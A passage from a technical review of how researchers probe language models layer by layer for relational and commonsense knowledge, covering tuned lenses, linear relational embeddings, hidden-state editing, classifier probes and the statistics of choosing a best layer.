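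- The later updates don't average to zero. Leaving them out removes a roughly constant amount that the output layer relies on, so the lens gives it a vector unlike any it normally receives.
- The coordinates drift with depth. A few dimensions with very large values appear at some layers and not others, and even without them the pattern of variation in the hidden states changes gradually from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the last.

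The logit lens systematically favours some words. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability the lens gives each word with the average from the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model was about 75 times the size of the other. If "cutting" ranks low at layer 5, it may be because the lens underrates the word in every sentence.

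### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct both problems with a learned translation for each layer:

TunedLens(h^(l)) = LogitLens(A_l h^(l) + b_l)

The vector b_l stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A_l converts layer l's coordinates into those of the last layer. Both start by making no change. Training then adjusts them for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each to bring the resulting word probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the model and its output matrix stay fixed. For a model as wide as BERT-base, A_l and b_l together have about 590,000 parameters, 1/41 as many as a BERTnesia decoder.

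The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested, and it had much less bias. A translation learned for one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, which fits the idea of gradual drift. They also identified the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens's output. Removing these directions from the model's own hidden states tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the lens appears to use much of the same information as the model.

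A probe's training target limits what one can conclude about the model's knowledge. A BERTnesia decoder learns to predict the word that appeared in the text, whereas the tuned lens learns to match the model's final prediction, right or wrong. Training therefore does little to teach the lens anything the model doesn't express. This helps keep the lens from solving the task itself, but also makes it poorly suited to finding knowledge that never reaches the output. If the tuned lens ranked "fly" first at a middle layer for a misleading prompt such as "Talk? Birds can ____", that would be good evidence that the model had the answer available at that layer. If "fly" never appeared among the lens's top predictions, the model might still hold it in a form that rarely affects its output.

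Neither lens is a natural choice for BERT. Belrose and colleagues designed theirs mainly for models such as GPT-2, which normalise the input to each attention and MLP step but not the running sum. BERT normalises the sum itself after every addition, so later updates don't simply add to the earlier hidden state. A layer profile from BERTnesia and one from a lens therefore differ in the model, the readout and the training target, any of which could explain a difference between the two curves.

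### Replacing the later layers with a linear map

The lenses predict the next word. At "knife" in "A knife is used for", the next word is "is", so they may not show "cutting" there even if the hidden state contains it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, instead developed a readout for a specific relation. They take the hidden state s at the last token of the subject (the head of a triple) and test whether a linear map can use it to predict the final hidden state o, from which the model produces the answer.

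The model computes o from s through many non-linear steps. Call this whole computation F, so that o = F(s) for a fixed prompt. Near one subject's hidden state s_0, a first-order approximation gives

F(s) ≈ F(s_0) + J(s − s_0) = Js + [F(s_0) − J s_0]

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of s on each number of o. This holds only close to s_0. To get a map for the whole relation, Hernandez and colleagues average over eight example subjects:

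W = the mean of J_i, and b = the mean of F(s_i) − J_i s_i.

In practice, this map underestimates how much o changes from one subject to another. Layer normalisation is part of the reason, because it rescales vectors on the way. For the relation between an object and its category, the actual change was about three times the predicted one. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply W by a constant β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, the GPT-style model they mainly used. The result is

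o ≈ βWs + b.

This map is called a linear relational embedding, although it is strictly affine because it adds a constant b. W and b come from the model's own computation rather than from training on labelled answers in the usual sense, so the probe has less room to learn the relation by itself. The experimenter does still choose the layer for each relation.

The map is judged by its faithfulness, which is the share of new subjects for which its top token matches the model's own top token given the full prompt. The map's top token comes from applying the output layer to βWs + b. Because faithfulness measures how well the map imitates the model, a shared mistake would count as a success, but Hernandez and colleagues tested only pairs that the model had answered correctly.

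### Results for commonsense relations

Eight of the dataset's 47 relations are commonsense relations, with 374 pairs in total. GPT-J answered an average of 219 of these correctly when given eight other pairs as examples.

| Relation | Closest ConceptNet relation | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J got right (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and its category | IsA | 76 | 52.7 |
| Word and its sentiment | none | 60 | 47.2 |
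| Task and tool | UsedFor | 52 | 30.6 |
| Substance and phase of matter | HasProperty | 50 | 30.4 |
| Worker and workplace | AtLocation | 38 | 18.2 |
| Fruit and inside colour | HasProperty | 36 | 10.2 |
| Task and type of person | none | 32 | 18.0 |
| Fruit and outside colour | HasProperty | 30 | 11.7 |

Mean faithfulness in GPT-J was 0.59 across all 47 relations, and almost half of them scored above 0.6. For the commonsense group, as for the others, the linear map imitated GPT-J better than four simpler methods, including the logit lens and a linear regression on the same eight examples. The map also worked much better on hidden states from intermediate layers than on the subject's input vectors, so the early layers must add something it depends on.

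The relation between tasks and tools, the closest of the eight to UsedFor(knife, cutting), was an exception. Hernandez and colleagues report that for this relation, and for the one between companies and their chief executives, the linear map doesn't match GPT-J's behavior. Because GPT-J often names the right tool, they suggest that it computes the answer non-linearly. The same readout may therefore fail for tools even if it works for another commonsense relation.

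These samples are also very small. With ten usable fruits, one fruit changes the faithfulness score by ten points. Relations with few possible answers, such as phases of matter, are easy to match by chance, so Hernandez and colleagues plot a random-guess baseline for each relation. None of the eight relations resembles ATOMIC's social inferences, and their evaluation would have trouble with those because it checks only the first token of the answer, so "to be helpful" and "to get thanked" would count as the same answer.

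### Why faithfulness falls in later layers

Hernandez and colleagues found that faithfulness depends strongly on the layer from which they take s. Their main example is the sport an athlete plays. With prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the map works well for layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, and then its faithfulness drops sharply.

They suggest that the hidden state at "Messi" holds facts about Messi in the middle layers, but that towards the top, facts about football give way to information for predicting the next word, "plays". To test this, they removed the words for the relation and gave the model lists such as "LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis" and "Lionel Messi". The next word was now the sport, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

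One layer profile peaks in the middle and the other keeps rising, even though the subject, answer and model are the same. BERTnesia's late rise fits the second pattern, since its decoders read the position where BERT has to produce the answer. GPT-J may still be able to name the sport after the profile falls at layer 17, because attention may already have copied the information to the end of the sentence.

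### The editing test

A linear map could succeed by detecting information that the model doesn't use. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by running the map backwards. Suppose the model says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet and Cat Stevens plays the guitar, with final hidden states o and o′. If o ≈ βWs + b holds for both, subtracting one equation from the other gives

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s), so s′ − s = (1/β) W^(−1)(o′ − o).

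Adding this difference to the hidden state for Miles Davis should make the model output "guitar". The experiments set β to 1 here because larger edits worked better. They also used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions in W, because the weak ones add mostly noise. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction.

The edits had an average success rate of 0.81 over all relations, well above the mean faithfulness of 0.59. Relations with more faithful maps were easier to edit (correlation 0.84). The edits did about as well as replacing the whole hidden state with the one for Cat Stevens. These results are much better evidence than decoding accuracy alone, because they show that the directions in W affect the answer.

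The 0.81 is a best case, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to make the edits work as well as possible. Editing is also an easier test than faithfulness, because an edit only has to push the hidden state far enough towards another subject's, while a faithful map has to produce the right answer out of the whole vocabulary. This may be why editing scored higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. It also means that a successful edit doesn't show that the model's own computation is linear.

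Editing the hidden state at late layers failed, and so did replacing it entirely. Attention at earlier layers had already passed on information about the original subject, which neither change could undo. The editing test therefore partly measures when the model reads the subject. Timing may also affect the results of causal tracing, which restores a hidden state in a corrupted input.

Hernandez and colleagues also used their maps to look for answers that are encoded in the model's hidden states but missing from its output. They repeated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, before prompting GPT-J to complete the sentence again. Over 11,891 prompts, the true answer was the model's top word in 2% of cases. When they applied the relation's map to the hidden state at the last mention of "England", the true answer ranked first in 54%. For encyclopedic facts, a misleading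 context often changes the output without removing the answer from the hidden state. The same may be true of "Talk? Birds can ____", but these prompts don't test that.

### Other ways to fit the map

A low faithfulness score may reflect how the researcher estimated the map. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes maps trained on many more examples, at every layer of five newer models with up to about 14 billion parameters. These maps predict the output layer's vector for the answer directly from the subject's hidden state, although Hernandez and colleagues had reported that a linear map could not do this. In the three models tested on Wikidata facts they knew, the maps got 53% to 55% right at the best layer, while always giving the most common answer got 14% to 18% right. Accuracy peaked about three-quarters of the way up the layers. But more training examples also create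 more opportunity for the probe itself to learn the relation, and all the subjects were named entities such as people, companies and films.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, also avoid the Jacobian, which they consider a crude approximation. They train a linear probe on the hidden state of a sentence alone to reproduce the probabilities the model gives when it is also asked a question about that sentence. For questions about tense, the probe matched Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities closely but Gemma-2-2B's much less well. Surface features were easiest to read in early layers and more abstract ones in middle layers. Results varied with the wording of the question, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had found almost no effect of wording in the four relations they checked. How far a linear map generalises therefore seems to depend on the relation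 as well as the model.

### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked why linear maps work for some relations and fail for others. In OLMo-3-7B, the map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, but the map for a person's father agreed only 7.5% of the time. They suspected that the difference depends mostly on what the model already associates with the subject.

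To test this they built an entity lens. It uses averaged Jacobians, as a linear relational embedding does, but takes them from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the gap. For a subject with hidden state s, and reference subjects s_i of the same type, the main version computes

the mean of J_i(s − s_i)

and applies the output layer to the result. For Russia, with other countries as references, the top words include "vodka" and "Kremlin". Rohweder and colleagues then checked how highly this list ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. The lens receives no information about the relation, yet its score for a relation correlated with faithfulness at ρ = 0.74 over 28 relations.

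A separate experiment helps explain how this is possible. Rohweder and colleagues split the linear map into a constant shared by all subjects and a term that depends on the subject. They tested it on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The complete map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its subject term with the one from the map for largest cities, but the constant alone gave none. In this case, the constant seems to select the relation, and the subject term supplies what the model associates with the country.

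The correlation varies with the model and the prompt. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models, and in three of them, including GPT-J, the ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better than the main entity lens. In Qwen3 8B, changing the neutral prompt moved the correlation between 0.24 and 0.73. The prediction is also poor when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. For example, a map can produce the correct gender for a name even if gender isn't something the name is known for.

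The 28 relations all have named entities as subjects, so they include none of the eight commonsense relations. Rohweder and colleagues excluded subjects such as tasks and occupations because "is known for" doesn't suit them. The prompt would work for some everyday objects, as in "A banana is known for", but the results could well be different. People seldom mention that bananas are yellow, and a model may represent a property clearly without treating it as something the object is known for.

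## Classifier probes for concept relations, physical properties and social inferences

A classifier probe needs only a label, whereas cloze probes and lenses need an answer that the model can output as a word. Classifier probes therefore also work for relations whose answers are long phrases and for feelings that a text never names.

### The recipe

A researcher can find out at which layers a frozen GPT-2 distinguishes UsedFor from AtLocation by training a separate classifier for each layer. The researcher first reduces each example to one vector h per layer, either by taking the hidden state at a chosen token or by averaging over several tokens (pooling). Each layer's classifier then turns h into label probabilities, softmax(Ah + b), and the researcher measures its accuracy on held-out examples.

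With K labels and hidden states of d numbers, A has K rows and d columns, and b has K entries. For five labels and GPT-2's 768-number hidden states, that makes 3,845 parameters per layer. Training looks for the A and b that minimise

−(1/N) × the sum over examples i of log p(y_i | h_i) + λ × the sum of the squared entries of A

where y_i is the correct label. The second term discourages large weights, which the probe could otherwise use to memorise individual examples. Researchers often choose λ by trying several values on parts of the training data.

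The choice of which token to probe matters because different positions hold different information. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) probes the last token of a question to test whether the model has already computed the answer. It uses another probe at the name of an entity to test whether the model has retrieved a fact about that entity. Averaging over all tokens avoids the choice but mixes information from the words of interest with information from the rest of the sentence.

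### What the input contributes

When both words of a pair are in the same sentence, attention can combine them before the probe reads anything. A linear probe depends on this. Before the first layer, the average of the word vectors gives UsedFor a score of the form

s(knife, cutting) = f(knife) + f(cutting) + b

where f is the contribution of each word. Suppose the probe correctly gives positive scores to (knife, cutting) and (bed, sleeping). The mismatched pairs (knife, sleeping) and (bed, cutting) contain the same four words, so their scores have the same total, and at least one of them must be positive too. The probe can learn which words tend to occur in UsedFor pairs, but not which of them belong together. If a linear probe at a later layer rejects both mismatched pairs, the model itself must have combined the words.

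When the two words are in separate sentences, the model never processes them together, and a linear probe can't compare them at any layer. A non-linear probe can, but then the probe rather than the model makes the comparison.

A third option is to give the model only one concept. The label then specifies the relation and the tail, so a classifier for "is used for cutting" takes the hidden state for "knife" and predicts yes or no. Every property needs its own classifier and enough positive examples to train it. For social inferences, the input is usually a description of a whole event, which may contain words that almost reveal the label.

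### Rebuilding WordNet from nine models

Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, tested whether models encode category relations, such as a poodle being a dog and an animal. These relations are close to ConceptNet's IsA. They tested nine models, including BERT, GPT-2, T5, and Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector. For each concept, they ran a separate example sentence through the model and kept the hidden states at the first token of the word. The probe compresses the two concepts' vectors, joins them, and uses a small neural network with 384 hidden units to predict whether one concept is a broader term for the other.

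Aspillaga and colleagues report that tests based on linear transformations did not recover WordNet's structure, and infer that the models encode it non-linearly. An ordinary linear classifier would be expected to fail anyway, because the model processes the two words separately.

No concept appeared in both the training and test sets. Where possible, each concept served equally often as the broader and the narrower term, so the probe gained little from learning that a word like "animal" is usually the broader one. With random vectors in place of the model's, accuracy was at chance, about 50%. This control is weaker than it looks, because the random vectors of new words have nothing in common with those of the training words, so any probe would fail on them.

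The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of real links found. On this balanced test, a classifier that always answered "yes" would score 66.7%.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer | F1 at best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | none | none | 78.8 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 13 | 80.3 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 12 | 80.7 |
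| BERT-base | 12 | 10 | 81.9 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14 | 81.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 5 | 82.7 |

GloVe, which has no layers and ignores context, comes within half a point of GPT-2 and about three points of BERT. Most of what this probe detects is therefore available from a fixed word vector. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that BERT and RoBERTa encode this knowledge in their top layers and ALBERT in its first ones. But in the base versions, RoBERTa does best at layer 5 and ALBERT at layer 12, which suggests that the position of the peak isn't very informative.

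They also used the probe to rebuild part of WordNet, with 46 concepts that it had not seen in training. If p(u, v) is the probe's probability that u is a broader term for v, one of their two measures of distance is

d(u, v) = 1 − p(u, v).

An algorithm then finds the tree that links all the concepts with the smallest total distance. The number of edits needed to turn this tree into WordNet's measures how much the two differ. BERT's tree needed an average of 49 edits across the two distance measures, GPT-2's 55, GloVe's 58 and Word2Vec's 59. Even the best tree needed more than one edit per concept, although it captured the main categories.

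A classifier can score well on pairs and still produce a poor graph. The 46 concepts form 2,070 ordered pairs, but a tree has only 45 direct links, so even a low rate of false positives produces many wrong connections. The errors also cluster in certain subjects. For taxonomic groups, F1 was 66% with GloVe, 48% with BERT and 30% with GPT-2. Aspillaga and colleagues suspect that the example sentences hurt the contextual models' scores on these groups, because another concept would often have fitted them just as well.

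### Five kinds of word pair

Diera and Scherp put both words of a pair in one sentence, such as "The word A relates to B", and used a linear probe. They tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6, 12 and 32 layers. They drew 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of the four relations and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three sentence templates, which gave 15,000 examples. No word occurred in both the training and test sets.

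| Type of pair | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Broader term | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Narrower term | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Guessing would score 0.20. Antonyms were the easiest relation for all three models, even though BERT had confused them with synonyms in the cloze tests. Both results can hold because a hidden state can contain a distinction that the output layer doesn't use when it predicts a word. Diera and Scherp also found that the cosine similarity between word vectors hardly separated the relations in GPT-2 and Llama, so the probe must have relied on particular directions in the hidden state.

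Diera and Scherp describe synonyms as the hardest relation throughout. But on Llama, synonyms and broader terms are nearly tied at the best layer, and broader terms are harder when averaged over all layers (0.66, against 0.72 for synonyms). The best-layer figures are slightly too high because Diera and Scherp picked that layer using the test set.

The peaks were broad and unstable. The accuracy-weighted average layer was near the middle of the network for every relation, but the confidence intervals for the best layer covered much of the depth. Probes generally worked better on a layer's full output than on its attention or MLP update alone. However, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four newer models, probes classified relations between entities better from the separate contributions of individual attention heads than from the full attention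 output or the MLP states. Where a relation seems easiest to read therefore also depends on how finely the researcher divides the layer.

Reversing a pair such as dog and animal should change its label from "broader term" to "narrower term". When Diera and Scherp tested this, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on pairs originally labelled as broader terms and from 0.89 to 0.65 on those labelled as narrower terms. If the hidden states had contained no information about order, the probe would have repeated its original answers and got most reversed pairs wrong. Diera and Scherp conclude that models represent the two directions unequally. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since a reversed narrower-term pair belongs to the class on which the probe was less accurate in the main test.

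Changing the wording had a larger effect on the layer profile and made Llama's accuracy curve much more sharply peaked. With the new template "A occurs with B", its accuracy averaged over all layers and relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47, but the best layers reached 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the original templates.

### Patching features and reading the probe

Diera and Scherp then changed parts of the hidden state to see how the probe's output changed. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, here with 32,768 entries. For each relation, they selected the 256 to 296 features with the largest weights in a linear probe. In one test they inserted these features into unrelated pairs, and in the other they removed them from pairs that had the relation.

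They measured the result by the probe's margin for the target relation t,

margin = score(t) − the highest score among the other three relations,

which leaves out the "unrelated" class. On Llama, inserting the features raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the target relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them made the probe abandon a correct answer in 62% of test cases for antonyms, 41% for narrower terms, 35% for broader terms and 24% for synonyms. The effects on GPT-2 were small, at no more than 9 points for insertion and 14% for removal. Pythia's were somewhat larger but unstable.

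These tests measure the output of the probe, not of Llama. If z_j is the strength of feature j and w_j its weight in the probe, changing the features changes the probe's score by

the sum over the selected features j of w_j × (new z_j − old z_j).

Diera and Scherp chose the features with the largest w_j, so some effect on the probe was almost guaranteed. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect, but their weights would usually be smaller. The results are still useful for comparing relations. For example, broader terms were easy to insert but hard to remove, which suggests that many features carry overlapping evidence for them. Diera and Scherp make no claim about the words Llama would produce after such a change.

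### Objects, properties and uses

WordNet's relations mostly concern word meanings, while Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, tested whether language representations capture what objects are like and what people do with them. They call the actions people can take with an object its affordances; boots, for instance, can be worn, laced up and kicked off. Their first dataset pairs 514 object names with 50 properties, and three workers judged each pair. The second covers 1,024 objects in photographs, with the same properties and three common actions for each object.

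For BERT, they wrote a sentence such as "An accordion is squishy" and read the final layer's hidden state at the marker that opens the input. They fine-tuned the whole model because it performed poorly otherwise, so the BERT results show what the model could learn from the training examples rather than what it encoded before fine-tuning. For GloVe, they trained only a small network on top of the word vectors. The scores below are F1 with every judgement counted equally.

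| Task | Most common answer | GloVe | BERT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property, names only | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Object and property, photographed objects | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Object and action | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Action and property | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

In the last task, a model judges, for example, whether something that people plug in uses electricity. Forbes and colleagues conclude that models can associate objects with properties and actions, but can't reason from one to the other. Whether the table supports this depends on how one averages the scores. BERT comes close to the human score when each judgement counts equally, but when each property counts equally, it scores 0.25 and humans score 0.67. BERT predicted some properties perfectly and others not at all.

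The task is also difficult to score. Forbes and colleagues had no direct labels for what an action implies, so they used the properties of the objects that people performed it on, even though people pick up objects as different as bananas and cups. The human score comes from one expert's answers to 50 questions, without the photographs. Forbes and colleagues found no link between how common a word is and how well BERT did on it, and inferred that more data would not help such models. This is weak evidence, because they compared words within one model from 2018 and did not vary the amount of training text.

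For the attribute test in *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code*, Da and Kasai (2019) trained a logistic classifier for each attribute without fine-tuning BERT. Their data came from the CSLB norms, in which people list the properties of everyday things. Each input was a full sentence, such as "A shirt is made of cotton", which BERT-large turned into a single vector. They trained each classifier on all the objects except one, tested it on the remaining object, and repeated this until every object had been the test case.

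The median F1 over attributes was 82.7% for BERT and 46.1% for GloVe. BERT's median was 100% for categories ("is a boat"), 83.3% for visual properties, 80.0% for other perceptual properties, 78.3% for functions and 76.2% for encyclopedic facts. BERT did well on "does chop" and "made of wood" but poorly on "is chewy" and "has a strong smell", which people may rarely mention. "Is a toy" was also difficult, although it must be common in text.

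The comparison with GloVe overstates how much more information about objects BERT encodes. BERT processes the object and the attribute together, so its vector can reflect whether the whole sentence is plausible, while GloVe's vectors are the same in any sentence. Da and Kasai also added information on any ConceptNet relation between the object and the attribute, which raised the median to 90.7%. They take this as evidence that BERT doesn't encode some of the relevant information. But ConceptNet may list the correct answer directly, so the gain doesn't show whether BERT already encoded the same fact in a form that the classifier couldn't use.

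Neither of these 2019 experiments compared layers. Da and Kasai checked whether an attribute's score predicted BERT's success on related reading-comprehension questions. Across 193 questions about 92 attributes, they found no clear pattern, though accuracy was less consistent for attributes with low scores.

### Concept features through the layers of GPT-2

In *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021) used the same property norms to probe a 24-layer GPT-2. For each concept, they collected up to 500 sentences containing the word and averaged the hidden states at that word, layer by layer. They built a second set of vectors from the token just before the word. A separate linear classifier then predicted each property, such as whether the concept is used for cutting.

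| Properties | F1 at the word (%) | Best layer | F1 just before the word (%) | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 62.8 | 23 | 52.0 | 23 |
| Other perceptual | 44.0 | 23 | 38.1 | 23 |
| Functions | 42.7 | 21 | 35.3 | 23 |
| Visual | 42.5 | 23 | 36.3 | 23 |
| Encyclopedic | 37.7 | 23 | 30.9 | 23 |
| All | 45.7 | 21 | 38.4 | 23 |

These scores are much lower than those of Da and Kasai, but the experiments differ in the model, the input and the way they average over attributes. Derby and colleagues add a layer-by-layer profile. At the word itself, accuracy on properties rose through the network and peaked shortly before the last layer. When they instead compared distances between the same hidden states with human ratings of how similar or related two words are, the best layers came earlier, between 2 and 8.

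Derby and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 accumulates information about a concept because this helps it predict later words. The late layers may instead contain more information from the surrounding sentence. Sentences about knives often mention cutting, kitchens or weapons, so averaging over 500 of them summarizes the contexts in which "knife" occurs. This would also help explain why properties are readable just before the word appears. In "He cut the bread with a knife", the hidden state at "a" already includes information about cutting. Repeating the test with the same neutral sentence for every concept would help distinguish the two explanations.

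*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on 10,000 sentences that place one object above, below, to the left or to the right of another. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy was consistently high above layer 3. The sentences state the relation, so these probes test whether the model retains information from its input. Probing for the usual location of a wrench would instead test knowledge from training, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern of accuracy across layers.

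### Emotional reactions

Researchers have hardly probed ATOMIC layer by layer, and no published classifier probe of this kind seems to cover its relations. The closest work concerns how people feel after an event, as in ATOMIC's xReact relation.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from five families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 6,800 short descriptions of events by people who also reported what they had felt. The person who wrote "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", for example, reported pride. The models had to choose among 13 labels, including a neutral one. Tak and colleagues trained linear probes at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to name the emotion.

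In all ten models, accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, it stopped improving at layer 10. A probe with one hidden layer did considerably better than the linear probe in the early layers but also peaked around layer 10. The early layers therefore contained some information about the emotion in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

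These results are limited as evidence of social knowledge because Tak and colleagues kept only the examples that each model got right, at least 2,700 per model. The models matched the writers' own labels only about 40% of the time or slightly more, compared with about 50% for human readers. In the examples that were kept, the writer's emotion is always the same as the model's next word. A probe at the last token may therefore be detecting the model's upcoming answer, so the levelling-off at layer 10 is better evidence of when the model forms its answer than of where it stores knowledge about feelings.

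Unlike Diera and Scherp, Tak and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's activations changed its output. They replaced activations at the last token with those from an event with a different emotion. Swapping the attention updates switched the model's answer to that emotion mainly around layers 9 to 11 of the 1B model, close to where the probe's accuracy levelled off.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) report more baselines in *From Encoding to Generation*. They took 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions, ran them through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without asking a question, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens. They chose the best layer using only the training data and tested it once on the remaining 800 descriptions.

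| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the input vectors | 54.5 |
| Classifier using weighted word counts | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

A classifier using only word counts achieves most of the accuracy, which isn't surprising when a description of fear begins "I was scared". Classifiers using the model's layers score about nine points higher. Their accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17, and with 800 test items a difference of two or three points between layers could easily be chance. A measure of the separation between emotions in the hidden states peaked at layer 13 instead of layer 11.

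Accuracy also varied widely between pairs of emotions. A probe distinguishing only lonely from furious was right 98.8% of the time, but one distinguishing afraid from terrified scored 60.3%, slightly below the 61.4% for word counts. People would probably disagree about many of those cases too, since the labels differ mostly in intensity.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found the highest accuracy at layer 14 of LLaMA 3.2-3B and layer 27 of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. It tested only five depths per model (layers 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28 for LLaMA), so it would have missed a LLaMA peak at layer 11. The result is therefore consistent with the broad plateau that Bollepally and colleagues found.

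Very early peaks in probe performance need particular caution. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for some of the factors that make up an emotion occasionally did very well in the first few layers but poorly when applied to later ones. The paper suggests these probes had learned superficial features such as sentence length. That may be right, but the failure to transfer doesn't prove it. As Belrose and colleagues showed for the logit lens, the coordinates of the hidden states change with depth, so a probe can fail at a later layer even if the information is still there.

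### Other people's beliefs

Social inference also requires tracking what different people know. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on individual attention heads at every layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true given all the information in a story, and whether the story's protagonist would believe it. Probes on some heads could predict only the first, while probes on others could predict both.

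With so many heads, some will score well partly by chance, so the best ones need testing on fresh examples. The result also concerns a belief that follows from one story. ATOMIC's xIntent and xWant depend more on general expectations about people, such as why someone would make coffee for a friend, and a probe for beliefs doesn't test those.

### The layer results compared

The peaks in the table come from different models, inputs and labels, so differences between rows don't show that one kind of knowledge lies deeper in a network than another.

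| Relation type and source | Model | Input | Layers read | Where accuracy peaks | Controls and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader terms, Aspillaga and colleagues | Nine models, including BERT and GPT-2 | Two words in separate sentences | All | Layer 10 of 12 in BERT-base, 6 of 12 in GPT-2 | Random vectors, fixed word vectors, no shared concepts |
| Four word relations, Diera and Scherp | Pythia-70M, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B | Word pair in one sentence, averaged | All | Broad and unstable, mostly in the middle | Unrelated pairs, no shared words, reversed order, new wording |
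| Properties and actions, Forbes and colleagues | BERT-large, fine-tuned | Sentence about an object or action | Last | Not tested | Guessing, fixed word vectors, human answers |
| Object attributes, Da and Kasai | BERT-large | Object and attribute in one sentence | One output vector | Not tested | Fixed word vectors |
| Concept properties, Derby and colleagues | GPT-2, 24 layers | One concept, averaged over up to 500 sentences | All | Layers 21 to 23 | Position before the word, an older type of network |
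| Emotional reactions, Tak and colleagues | Ten models | Event and question, last token | All | Levels off at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B | Non-linear probe, other prompts |
| Emotions in situations, Bollepally and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Event description, averaged | All | Layer 11 of 28, similar from 8 to 17 | Shuffled labels, word counts, input vectors |

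## What a rising or peaking accuracy curve shows

Suppose a probe for UsedFor reaches its highest accuracy at layer 9 of a 12-layer model. The conclusion that the model holds the relation at layer 9 depends on four premises:

1. The probe reads UsedFor better at layer 9 than at any other layer.
2. Its accuracy reflects the model, and not the probe or the dataset.
3. The layer where a probe reads a relation best is the layer where the information arises.
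4. The model uses the information at that layer.

Control tasks test whether the probe's accuracy reflects the model, and interventions test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The accuracy curve across layers is relevant to the other two premises. If the curve is flat and noisy, there may be no meaningful best layer, and even a clear peak may have causes other than new information.

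### Finding the best layer

Noise can make one layer score highest even when the probe is equally accurate at every layer. Suppose the probe's true accuracy is 0.70 at all twelve layers and the test set has 500 items. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the twelve scores would be about 0.03 too high on average. Probes at neighbouring layers mostly get the same items right, so the actual excess is smaller, but chance would still determine which layer scored highest.

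Comparing two layers requires knowing how often only one of their probes is right. If that happens on 100 of the 500 items, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 0.02, so a lead of 0.01, or five items, is no reason to prefer either layer.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found that many profiles are this flat. They trained linear probes at every layer of ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them. When they took the hidden states from words in sentences, scores stayed at 80% to 90% of their peak through much of the network. The position of the peak also depended on which score they used. In the five BERT-style models, 30% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network by the ordinary score (R², the share of variance explained), but only 7% were there after they subtracted what the same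 probes scored on shuffled labels.

The best layer also varies by dataset. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using the hidden state at the last token of each answer. They compared the last 16 layers for probes trained on three datasets.

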